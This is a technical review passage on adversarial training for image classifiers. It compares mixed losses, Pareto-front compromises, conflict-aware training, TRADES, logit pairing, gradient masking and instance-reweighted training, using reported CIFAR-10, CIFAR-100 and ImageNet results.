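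*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that Stutz and colleagues also reject the idea of a conflict between natural and robust accuracy, by separating adversarial examples that still look like natural data from those that don't. These arguments have not removed the problem in practice, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

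### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

The best available compromises between natural and adversarial loss are the Pareto optimal models, those for which no other available model is at least as good on both losses and better on one. Together, these models form the Pareto front. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses can miss parts of the front, even if the weight a takes every value from 0 to 1.

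Suppose only three models are available. Model A has a natural loss of 0.1 and an adversarial loss of 1.0, model B has 0.6 for both, and model C has 1.0 and 0.1. All three are Pareto optimal. The table gives their mixed losses.

| Adversarial share a | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
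| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

B never has the lowest mixed loss, because A beats it for every share below 0.56 and C beats it for every share above 0.44. On a graph of adversarial loss against natural loss, B lies above the straight line from A to C, and minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses never selects a point above such a line. If B's losses were 0.5 instead of 0.6, it would have the lowest mixed loss for shares between 0.44 and 0.56.

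Other rules do select B, such as minimising the natural loss among models with an adversarial loss of at most 0.7, or minimising the larger of the two losses. But a user who can keep two models can do better than B by tossing a coin for each input to choose between A and C, which gives an average of 0.55 on each loss.

The problem doesn't arise for logistic regression because both losses are convex in the parameters, meaning that the loss at the average of two sets of parameters is never higher than the average of their losses. The Pareto front therefore has no dents, and we can reach every point on it by choosing the right share. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so dents are possible, but the example can't show whether they exist or how deep they are.

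### Conflicting gradients

Xue and colleagues argue that weighted sums do miss the Pareto front in practice, and that conflicting gradients are the main cause. Let g_n be the gradient of the natural loss with respect to the parameters and g_a the gradient of the adversarial loss. They measure conflict as

μ = ‖g_n‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_n, g_a))

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The measure is zero if the gradients point the same way. For gradients of given lengths, it is largest if they point in opposite directions.

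Their theorem limits μ to a multiple of ε² when the budget restricts the perturbation's Euclidean length, and to a multiple of d²ε² in the maximum norm, where d is the number of input values. The proof assumes a small perturbation δ, which changes the natural gradient by roughly Hδ. The matrix H describes how that gradient depends on the input. Substituting g_a = g_n + Hδ gives

μ = ½‖Hδ‖² − ½(‖g_n‖ − ‖g_a‖)² ≤ ½‖Hδ‖²

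The right-hand side grows at most with the square of the perturbation's length. If the perturbation is bounded by ε in the maximum norm, that square is at most dε², so the proof supports a tighter limit than the one stated.

The theorem only sets an upper limit on conflict, so conflict could be zero at every budget even though the limit rises. The evidence that conflict grows with the budget comes from experiments. Xue and colleagues trained logistic regression on an equal mix to tell handwritten ones from twos, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, and μ grew almost quadratically. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the worst-case perturbation for this classifier is known exactly. But conflict is supposed to explain why a weighted sum misses part of the Pareto front, and this classifier's losses are convex, so a weighted sum can reach the whole front even as conflict grows.

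At a Pareto-optimal model, the gradients of the natural and adversarial losses point in exactly opposite directions unless one of them is zero. If they pointed any other way, a small change to the parameters could lower both losses. Opposed gradients can therefore mean that training has found a good compromise instead of getting stuck at a bad one.

#### The projection rule

Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training replaces the fixed share with a target γ for the cosine between the update and the natural gradient. In each step, it computes both gradients and the cosine φ between them. If φ is at most γ, the update is

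g* = g_a + k · g_n, with k = ‖g_a‖ (γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²)) / (‖g_n‖√(1 − γ²))

This adds just enough of the natural gradient to bring the cosine between g* and g_n up to γ. If φ is already greater than γ, the update uses g_n alone.

The rule amounts to a mixed loss whose share, a = 1/(1 + k), changes at every step. For example, with γ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, k is 1.33 and the share is 0.43 when the gradients are at right angles (φ = 0). The share falls to 0.375 when the gradients conflict (φ = −0.6) and rises to 0.68 when they mostly agree (φ = 0.6).

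The formula has two odd consequences. As φ approaches γ from below, the share approaches 1, but just above γ it drops to 0. This drop could end adversarial training for a network that masks its gradients, because attacks on such a network barely change the image. The two gradients then nearly coincide, and the rule trains on the natural loss alone. The formula also gives an update of zero when the gradients are exactly opposite (φ = −1). Xue and colleagues motivate their method with this same case, because a plain sum of the two gradients can cancel out and stop training.

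#### Results and how far to trust them

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack includes FAB and AutoPGD, the self-tuning version of PGD.

| Attack and ε | Equal mix (a = 0.5) | Conflict-aware (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 38.8% | 70.3% |
| AutoPGD, 8/255 | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| AutoPGD, 32/255 | 15.9% | 44.6% |
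| FAB, 8/255 | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| FAB, 32/255 | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | – | 35.2% |

Under PGD, the new method appears 27 points more robust than the equal mix, and it is also more accurate on clean images. But its accuracy drops by only four points when the perturbation budget is quadrupled, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to an eighth of its full range. Such a small drop is a symptom of gradient masking. The equal mix also keeps 38.8% accuracy at the largest budget, so the PGD attack may have been weak.

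At the original budget, the new method's accuracy is 74.4% under PGD but only 35.2% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed an adversarial example on at least 39% of the test images. Xue and colleagues' tables give no AutoAttack result for the equal mix on CIFAR-10, so the size of any real improvement over it is unknown. For comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* reports 44.33% for ordinary PGD training on the same dataset and budget, though with different training settings.

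The trade-off also reappears under AutoAttack. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increased natural accuracy from 86.6% to 90.1%. Robust accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.2% under AutoPGD but fell from 35.2% to 24.7% under AutoAttack.

Xue and colleagues ran the gradient-free Square Attack to rule out gradient masking. Conflict-aware networks were 73–75% accurate under the attack, compared with 68% for the equal mix. But an undefended ResNet-18, trained only on the natural loss, was still 70.3% accurate, so the attack was too weak to rule out masking in the other networks.

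They also report better trade-offs when fine-tuning pretrained vision transformers, and smaller gains on CIFAR-100. In the version published in 2025, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that manipulating gradients requires substantial computing resources for large models, and recommend using the method to fine-tune a small set of parameters instead of the whole network.

Waseda and colleagues' test of whether reducing conflict helps is more reliable because they used AutoAttack. They studied a slightly different conflict, between the classification losses and their penalty on differences between clean and adversarial representations. To reduce it, they treated the clean representation as fixed, so the penalty could only pull the adversarial representation towards the clean one.

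For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the cosine between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% to 45.2%. Across two networks and two datasets, robust accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.9 points. The method was more useful in networks with separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, where natural accuracy rose in all four cases, by 1.1 to 5.2 points, and robust accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. Reducing conflict between the gradients can therefore improve the balance, but it doesn't reliably make a network more robust.

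### Letting the share vary

With a fixed share, anyone who wants a different balance also has to train again. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) makes the share *a* an input to the network and trains on many values of it, so the user can change the value later without retraining. Each value still stands for a weighted sum, so the method makes it easier to move along the front but gives no new way to reach a compromise like B.

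The share can also change during training. Zou and colleagues used a small coefficient early, to favour natural accuracy, and a larger one later, to favour robustness. They used TRADES, where the coefficient weights a loss term that compares the network's predictions on clean and adversarial images.

Waseda and colleagues set the share, a, in each epoch to the network's accuracy on clean training images in the previous epoch. The share is 0.6 when the network gets 60% of them right and rises to 0.95 if accuracy reaches 95%. This avoids having to tune the share by hand, but it doesn't guarantee the best final balance.

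*Generalist++* (2025) trains several learners, each on its own goal, such as natural accuracy or robustness, instead of combining the goals as terms in one loss. It periodically merges the learners' parameters into one model. The learners can use different training settings, which a single weighted sum doesn't allow.

#### Robust Alignment

A single coefficient also treats every image alike, though the perturbation may matter more for some than for others. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Alignment* with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They defined boundary samples as images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can cause it to misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, or 0.8/255. They then reduced the training perturbation for these images to that level or to zero.

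Reducing the perturbation for the chosen images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved natural accuracy. Reducing it for the other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness. With no perturbation, an image's adversarial loss equals its natural loss, so the experiment in effect sets a to zero for the chosen images. The result may depend on how many images meet the definition, because changing the loss on a small group has little effect on the average loss.

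Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full perturbations of boundary samples complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust. They propose that a network's internal representation should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. If h(x) is the representation at some layer and Δ is the full adversarial perturbation, the condition for every μ between 0 and 1 is

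h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x + Δ) − h(x))

Here μ is the fraction of the perturbation applied, so half the perturbation should cause half the change. Training can't enforce this directly at every layer, so Wang, Ye and colleagues instead give boundary samples a smaller, fixed perturbation and add a penalty. They make two randomly altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and attack both. The penalty encourages the network's prediction on a blend of the attacked copies to match the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies. They report better trade-offs than four standard methods and 14 related ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

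#### Remembering earlier attacks

In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) suggest that the balance is also worse because the network forgets old adversarial examples during training. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a network trained on the adversarial examples of epoch 116 misclassified some adversarial examples that it had classified correctly an epoch earlier. Their method stores the examples from the last K epochs and adds a term for each of those epochs to the TRADES loss, each with its own coefficient. An old example counts for more when the network gives its true class a low probability. Reusing old examples takes less computation than generating new ones, but the method requires choosing several coefficients instead of one.

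## What changes when the second term compares predictions instead of labels?

The model only has to give the altered image about the same prediction as the original, even if that prediction is wrong. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TRADES. It keeps the natural loss and replaces the adversarial loss with a measure of the difference between the two predictions. With matched training settings on CIFAR-10, TRADES is about two points more robust than all-adversarial training and about two points less accurate on clean images. In some training runs, gradient masking makes it look much more robust than it is.

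### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues start by dividing a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the prediction. All-adversarial training lowers the sum of the two. TRADES is designed to control them separately, so a user can put more weight on either one.

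Training can't minimise these errors directly, because counts of mistakes give no useful gradient. The natural loss stands in for the natural error. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the model gets the unaltered input right, which can only make the quantity larger. This leaves the probability that some permitted perturbation changes the prediction, and they replace that with a smooth measure of the change. Their proof covers two classes, and they describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic. The resulting loss is

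L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The label y appears only in the first term, so the second can also use unlabelled images.

The training attack also changes, since PGD now maximises the KL divergence. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the original image, so the attack starts by adding a little random noise.

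### A confidently misclassified cat

The toy classifier of cats and dogs shows how the two versions of the second term differ. Suppose an unusual cat has the pixels (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9). Its cat logit is −4.8, so the classifier is more than 99% sure that it is a dog. The table compares this cat with the faint cat from earlier, at ε = 0.1.

| | Faint cat | Misclassified cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 0.6 | −4.8 |
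| Probability of "cat" | 0.646 | 0.008 |
| Natural loss | 0.437 | 4.808 |
| Adversarial loss | 1.037 | 6.002 |
| KL divergence in TRADES | 0.175 | 0.009 |
| The same, multiplied by β = 6 | 1.049 | 0.054 |

The misclassified cat's adversarial loss is almost six times as large as the faint cat's, but its KL divergence is only about a twentieth as large. An attack can only move the misclassified cat's probability of "cat" from 0.8% to somewhere between 0.2% and 2.7%, so the prediction hardly changes.

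When a model gives an image the same wrong label with and without the attack, the mixed loss penalises the mistake twice, once on the clean image and once on the altered one. In TRADES, the natural loss penalises the mistake, and the second term, a KL divergence between the clean and altered predictions, acts mainly on images whose predictions an attack can change. The KL term trains the model to keep its prediction stable, whether right or wrong, whereas the adversarial loss trains it to give the correct label everywhere within the attack budget.

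For the misclassified cat, the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence raises the probability of "cat" to 2.7%, which moves the prediction towards the right answer. As a side effect, the second term discourages that move, because Zhang and colleagues dropped the condition that the unaltered input is classified correctly.

The two losses also differ at the extremes. Even at a = 1, the mixed loss rewards correct labels. In TRADES, the natural loss becomes negligible as β grows without limit, and a model can minimise the KL term by giving every input the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1 whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error but a robust error of 100%. One that labels every input positive has natural and robust errors of 50%, and TRADES tends towards this constant classifier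 as β rises.

For this reason, β cannot generally be converted to a value of a. The two methods coincide only for an image that the model classifies correctly with complete confidence. The KL divergence then equals the adversarial loss on the same altered image, so β = 6 corresponds to a = 6/7, or about 0.86.

### What the coefficient does in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of coefficients and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

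| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered natural accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered natural accuracy by two. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, natural accuracy stayed above 99% for all values of β tested. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 or 6 in their main experiments, and 6 became the usual choice for CIFAR-10. *SORA* still uses it in 2026.

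### TRADES against all-adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues originally found a large advantage when they trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Mixed loss, adversarial examples from PGD | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
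| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The mixed loss in this table follows Kurakin and colleagues but uses PGD instead of their one-step attack. With β = 1, TRADES had higher natural and robust accuracy than all-adversarial training. With β = 6, its robust accuracy was nearly ten points higher than that of all-adversarial training, but its natural accuracy was 2.4 points lower. On MNIST, both methods had about 96% accuracy under PGD. A TRADES entry won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions.

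Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test the TRADES network and two networks trained only on adversarial examples. The attack lowered the TRADES network's CIFAR-10 score only moderately, but the network had no advantage over a better-trained competing network. The table splits the results into the two kinds of error. The boundary error is a lower bound, since a stronger attack might find more.

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
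|---|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| All-adversarial with early stopping | 14.7% | 31.9% | 53.4% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 31.8% | 53.1% |

The second network came from Rice, Wong and Kolter, who stopped training before its robustness to new images began to decline. It matches TRADES on both kinds of error. On MNIST, TRADES had 92.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 88.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

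*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains much of the confusion on CIFAR-10. The published TRADES code stops training early, one epoch after it lowers the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), so the first comparison was between a method that stopped early and one that did not. Papers also used different amounts of weight decay. Pang and colleagues retrained both methods with matched settings on a WideResNet-34-10 at ε = 8/255.

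| Weight decay | All-adversarial: natural / AutoAttack | TRADES: natural / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% |

TRADES gains 1.6 to 2.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.6 to 2.0 points of natural accuracy. Changing the weight decay raises robust accuracy by about three points with almost no loss of natural accuracy, so it matters more than the choice between the two losses. Most of the original ten-point lead therefore came from how the networks were trained. The remaining difference looks more like a different balance between natural and robust accuracy than an improvement in the trade-off itself.

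### Adversarial logit pairing

A year before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had added a comparison of predictions to the mixed loss without removing anything. Their loss is an equal mix of natural and adversarial loss (a = 0.5) plus

λ · D(z(x), z(x + δ))

where z(x) is the vector of logits and D is a squared-error type of penalty on the difference between two such vectors. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training gives both versions of an image the same label, but no signal that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class.

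Comparing logits differs from comparing probabilities. In the toy example, the strongest attack on the label lowers the cat logit by 1.2 for both the faint cat and the misclassified one, so both receive the same pairing penalty. The misclassified cat also keeps its large adversarial loss, because logit pairing adds a stability penalty to the mixed loss, whereas TRADES replaces part of that loss.

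Kannan and colleagues reported that on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, pairing raised accuracy from 3.9% with the equal mix to 27.9% against attacks of up to ten steps aimed at a chosen wrong class. The gains on smaller datasets were modest, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) refuted the ImageNet claim within a few months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 cut its accuracy sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. The loss surface around the images was bumpy, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

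This result does not settle what pairing adds to the mixed loss. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also points out that the network Engstrom and colleagues broke had trained on clean images plus the pairing term, not on the full mix. The paper attacked the full version on Tiny ImageNet with 400 PGD steps and 100 restarts. Pairing raised the equal mix's accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%, but all-adversarial training without pairing reached 16.3%. Under a ten-step attack, all three had scored between 25% and 27%.

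Xie and Yuille found a similar ranking on ImageNet. Their re-implementation scored 23.0% against a 2,000-step attack, slightly above the 20.9% of the plain mix and well below all-adversarial training. It did far better than the released network mainly because they trained with 30 PGD steps. A nearly identical set-up trained with ten steps, the number Kannan and colleagues had used, scored 47.3% against a ten-step attack and 3.3% against a 2,000-step attack.

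Even the two-point gain from pairing depends on the network's design. With separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, adding pairing lowered the score from 38.3% to 35.3%.

### When TRADES overestimates robustness

TRADES is similar enough to logit pairing to be suspected of gradient masking too. Li, Liang and colleagues confirmed gradient masking in some TRADES training runs in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 twice with the same settings (β = 3) but different random seeds.

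| Run | Natural accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher natural accuracy and higher robust accuracy under PGD, so anyone who relied on PGD would have preferred it, but it has half the robustness under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack also lowers accuracy more than PGD does, which suggests gradient masking.

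Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | 256 images | 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small coefficients, small batches and high learning rates made the problem more common. With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed it in all ten runs. The problem was also more common on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6.

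At the usual β = 6, only two of 50 CIFAR-100 runs were unstable across all the batch sizes and learning rates tried, so the standard TRADES baseline is mostly safe. The risk is greater for someone who lowers β to gain natural accuracy and checks the result only with PGD. One group of CIFAR-100 runs with β = 1 and a falling learning rate averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

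The instability seems to come from the KL term. Its gradient spiked when a run went wrong, while the gradient of the natural loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Label leaking can cause the same symptom, but the TRADES attack never uses the label. Li and colleagues suggest the network instead overfits to the training attack and settles where gradient-based attacks can no longer change its predictions.

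A measure called the first-order stationary condition can detect gradient masking during training. It uses the slope of the loss at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation budget. The value is close to zero when the attack has converged and jumps when gradient masking begins, even if accuracy under PGD barely changes.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch caused a large change in the parameters. The proposed remedy imitates this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever the measure exceeds a threshold after an epoch. It also never selects a network from an epoch above the threshold. On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% of regular runs. Natural accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.9%.

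*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists the finding among the open problems in gradient masking and notes that no single procedure yet detects masking in every setting.

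## In what sense does the mixed loss treat all adversarial examples equally?

The mixed loss multiplies every adversarial example's loss by the same coefficient. The examples still affect training very unequally, because cross-entropy produces larger gradients for inputs that the model gets wrong. Zeng and colleagues argue that training should give extra weight to a model's most vulnerable inputs, because an attacker can concentrate on them. In their tests, accuracy falls sharply when vulnerable inputs count for more, but only because the same mistakes get more weight. They did not test the mixed loss itself.

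### The argument

The adversarial share, a, sets the balance between unaltered and altered inputs, but it can't make one altered image count for more than another. In the ImageNet recipe of Kurakin and colleagues, every adversarial image has the same relative weight of 0.3. Each image gets its own ε, but this is drawn at random, whether or not the image is vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs", but the attack searches for the hardest version of each image without selecting the images that are hardest.

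Some images are much easier to attack than others. An image near the decision boundary needs only a small perturbation to cross it, and a model can be much less robust on some classes than on others. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin et al., 2023) cites a CIFAR-10 model with about 49% robust accuracy on average but only 14% on its weakest class. An attacker who used only images from that class would succeed 86% of the time, while one who picked images at random would succeed about 51% of the time.

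If the attacker picks input i with probability qᵢ, the expected loss is Σ qᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on that input. The plain average is too low whenever the attacker favours inputs with high losses. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training should minimise a weighted loss instead. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because the plain average can understate every model's risk and still rank the models correctly. Researchers also disagree about which inputs should get more weight. Wang, Ye and colleagues call the treatment of points near the boundary an open question, and describe methods that give these points less weight or smaller perturbations.

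### The weight and the training algorithm

Zeng and colleagues measure vulnerability by the margin M in probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, and compute it on the perturbed image. The image's weight is

exp(−c · M)

where c sets the strength of the weighting (they call it α). With c = 2, the weight is 0.14 at a margin of 1, exactly 1 at the boundary, and 7.4 at a margin of −1. Training works like all-adversarial training, except that the weight enters both the attack and the update. PGD starts from a slightly noisy copy of each image and maximises exp(−c · M) · L, and the parameter update then lowers the total of these weighted losses.

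With only two classes, the weight would not change which perturbation is worst, because the weight and the loss both rise as the probability of the true class falls. With more classes, the weight also depends on the strongest wrong class, so the attack can increase the weighted loss further by concentrating probability on one wrong class instead of spreading it over several.

The weight keeps rising past the decision boundary as the model becomes more confidently wrong, so an image far on the wrong side gets more weight than one the model barely gets right. The argument about small perturbations applies to images the model barely gets right. A mislabeled image in the dataset could also receive a very large weight.

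Zeng and colleagues also don't rescale the weights to average 1. On an easy dataset such as MNIST, most margins are close to 1, so at c = 2 most weights are close to 0.14. In plain gradient descent, such small weights act like a lower learning rate, which may explain some of the difference from unweighted training.

### Cross-entropy already favours hard examples

In logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin in logits has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. This slope determines how strongly an example affects the parameters. Two adversarial examples with margins of −1 and +4 have the same coefficient in the loss, but the size of the slope is 0.731 for the first and 0.018 for the second, about one-fortieth as large.

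The three cats from earlier show the same effect. The table gives their values after an attack with ε = 0.1.

| | Clear cat | Faint cat | Misclassified cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in logits | 4.8 | −0.6 | −6.0 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.992 | 0.354 | 0.002 |
| Pull from cross-entropy, 1 − p | 0.008 | 0.646 | 0.998 |
| Weight exp(−c · M) at c = 2 | 0.14 | 1.79 | 7.32 |

Cross-entropy alone gives the faint cat about 79 times the pull of the clear cat. The pulls remain unequal when the natural loss is mixed in. At a = 0.5, the combined pull is 0.5 for the faint cat and 0.005 for the clear one. But the pull can never exceed 1, so the misclassified cat's pull is only 1.5 times the faint cat's. Cross-entropy therefore gives examples at risk of misclassification much more pull than safe ones, but gives badly wrong examples little more than slightly wrong ones.

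The extra weight multiplies the gap between the clear and faint cats by 13, and the gap between the faint and misclassified cats by 4. It therefore strengthens the emphasis that training already places on examples where the true class has low probability. In a deep network, the slope of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is still 1 − p, although the effect on the parameters also depends on how much each parameter affects the logits.

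The mixed loss gives every adversarial example the same coefficient and usually the same perturbation budget, but the examples do not contribute equally to the training gradient.

### The limit of weak weighting

Zeng and colleagues describe the mixed loss as the limiting case of their own method when c is small. This is a mistake. As c approaches 0, exp(−c · M) approaches 1 for every example, and the objective becomes

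Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This is all-adversarial training, with a = 1. It omits the natural loss on the unaltered images, and no value of c adds it. Their appendix correctly gives the limits at c = 0, where the method reduces to ordinary PGD training or to TRADES, depending on which one they added the weights to.

The share a divides the weight between natural and adversarial loss, while c divides the adversarial part among the examples. The mixed loss is therefore not the c = 0 case, and the error matters because it would lead readers to treat the unweighted baselines as evidence of how the mixed loss performs.

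### Three measures of accuracy

A non-uniform attack picks vulnerable inputs more often than others. To measure its effect, Zeng and colleagues report three accuracies:

- Uniform accuracy is ordinary robust accuracy under PGD, and every test image counts once.
- Sampled accuracy uses the same perturbed images, but each image counts in proportion to its weight exp(−c · M).
- Sampled accuracy under a weighted attack counts images in the same way, but PGD also maximises the weighted loss when it perturbs them.

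The printed formulas for the last two accuracies also divide by the number of test images. With 10,000 images, that would limit both accuracies to 0.01%, so the reported figures were evidently calculated without this division.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with ε = 0.031. Here c is the strength of the weighting in the test.

| Training | Uniform | Sampled, c = 1 | Sampled, c = 2 | Sampled, weighted attack, c = 2 |
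|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial | 49.29% | 25.09% | 11.66% | 9.72% |
| All-adversarial, reweighted | 49.53% | 26.49% | 13.19% | 10.81% |
| TRADES | 53.38% | 33.36% | 19.78% | 17.14% |
| TRADES, reweighted | 54.10% | 36.36% | 23.62% | 19.79% |

Accuracy for TRADES falls from 53.38% to 19.78% when vulnerable images get more weight, and reweighted training raises the weighted accuracy to 23.62%. The main table lists c = 2 for both reweighted TRADES and all-adversarial training, but the appendix lists the same all-adversarial results under c = 0.1.

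#### How much of the fall is arithmetic?

The fall from 53.38% to 19.78% comes entirely from weighting the images differently, since both tests use the same perturbed images and the network makes the same mistakes on them. Suppose a model classifies one image correctly with a margin of 0.5 and another incorrectly with a margin of −0.5. Its uniform accuracy is 50%. At c = 2 the weights are 0.37 and 2.72, so its sampled accuracy is 0.37 / 3.09, or 12%.

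Sampled accuracy is lower than uniform accuracy for any model that gets some images right and some wrong, because correct predictions have positive margins and weights below 1, while mistakes have negative margins and weights above 1. Raising c far enough would push sampled accuracy towards zero for every such model. The gap between the two accuracies therefore depends heavily on c, which Zeng and colleagues do not derive from the behaviour of any real attacker.

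The comparison between models is more informative, but it reflects confidence as well as robustness. In the two-image example, moving the misclassified image's margin from −0.5 to −0.1 raises sampled accuracy from 12% to 23%, although the model still gets that image wrong. Dividing all of a model's logits by a large number would bring every margin close to zero. Sampled accuracy on those images would return almost to uniform accuracy, even though no predicted label would change.

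Going by the published figures, the TRADES network's average mistake at c = 2 must have carried about 4.6 times the weight of its average correct prediction. Reweighted training reduced this ratio to 3.8. If the ratio had stayed at 4.6, the small rise in uniform accuracy would have lifted sampled accuracy only to 20.2%. Most of the improvement to 23.62% therefore came from less extreme margins, and less than half a point came from classifying more images correctly.

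On MNIST, reweighting raised the sampled accuracy of TRADES at c = 2 from 52.15% to 66.71%, while its uniform accuracy fell from 95.59% to 95.20%. On Tiny ImageNet, both measures rose slightly, sampled accuracy from 15.33% to 17.79% and uniform accuracy from 27.90% to 28.16%.

#### What the appendices add

Zeng and colleagues predict that the mixed loss would fail against an attacker who chooses vulnerable examples, but neither their main tables nor their appendices include a network trained with this loss. The closest baseline is TRADES, which keeps the natural loss and has higher sampled accuracy than all-adversarial training. But TRADES also replaces the adversarial loss with a comparison of predictions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the natural loss.

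One appendix repeats the test with a version of PGD that maximises a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The table gives the results for 20 steps, with c = 1 in the test.

| Training | Uniform, margin attack | Sampled, ordinary attack | Sampled, margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial | 45.63% | 25.09% | 17.62% |
| All-adversarial, reweighted | 45.62% | 26.49% | 18.53% |
| TRADES | 49.50% | 33.36% | 25.64% |
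| TRADES, reweighted | 48.95% | 36.36% | 25.70% |

For TRADES, the three-point gain from reweighting disappears, and uniform accuracy is half a point lower with reweighting than without it. For all-adversarial training, a gain of 0.9 points remains. Much of the benefit therefore depends on which loss the attacker maximises, even under the measure that Zeng and colleagues designed to show that benefit.

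### When can an attacker choose the input?

Most research on robustness assumes that the attacker cannot choose the starting input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed the literature and found more than fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random input and may perturb it slightly. They looked for real attacks that fit these rules and found that many attackers have more freedom than the rules allow.

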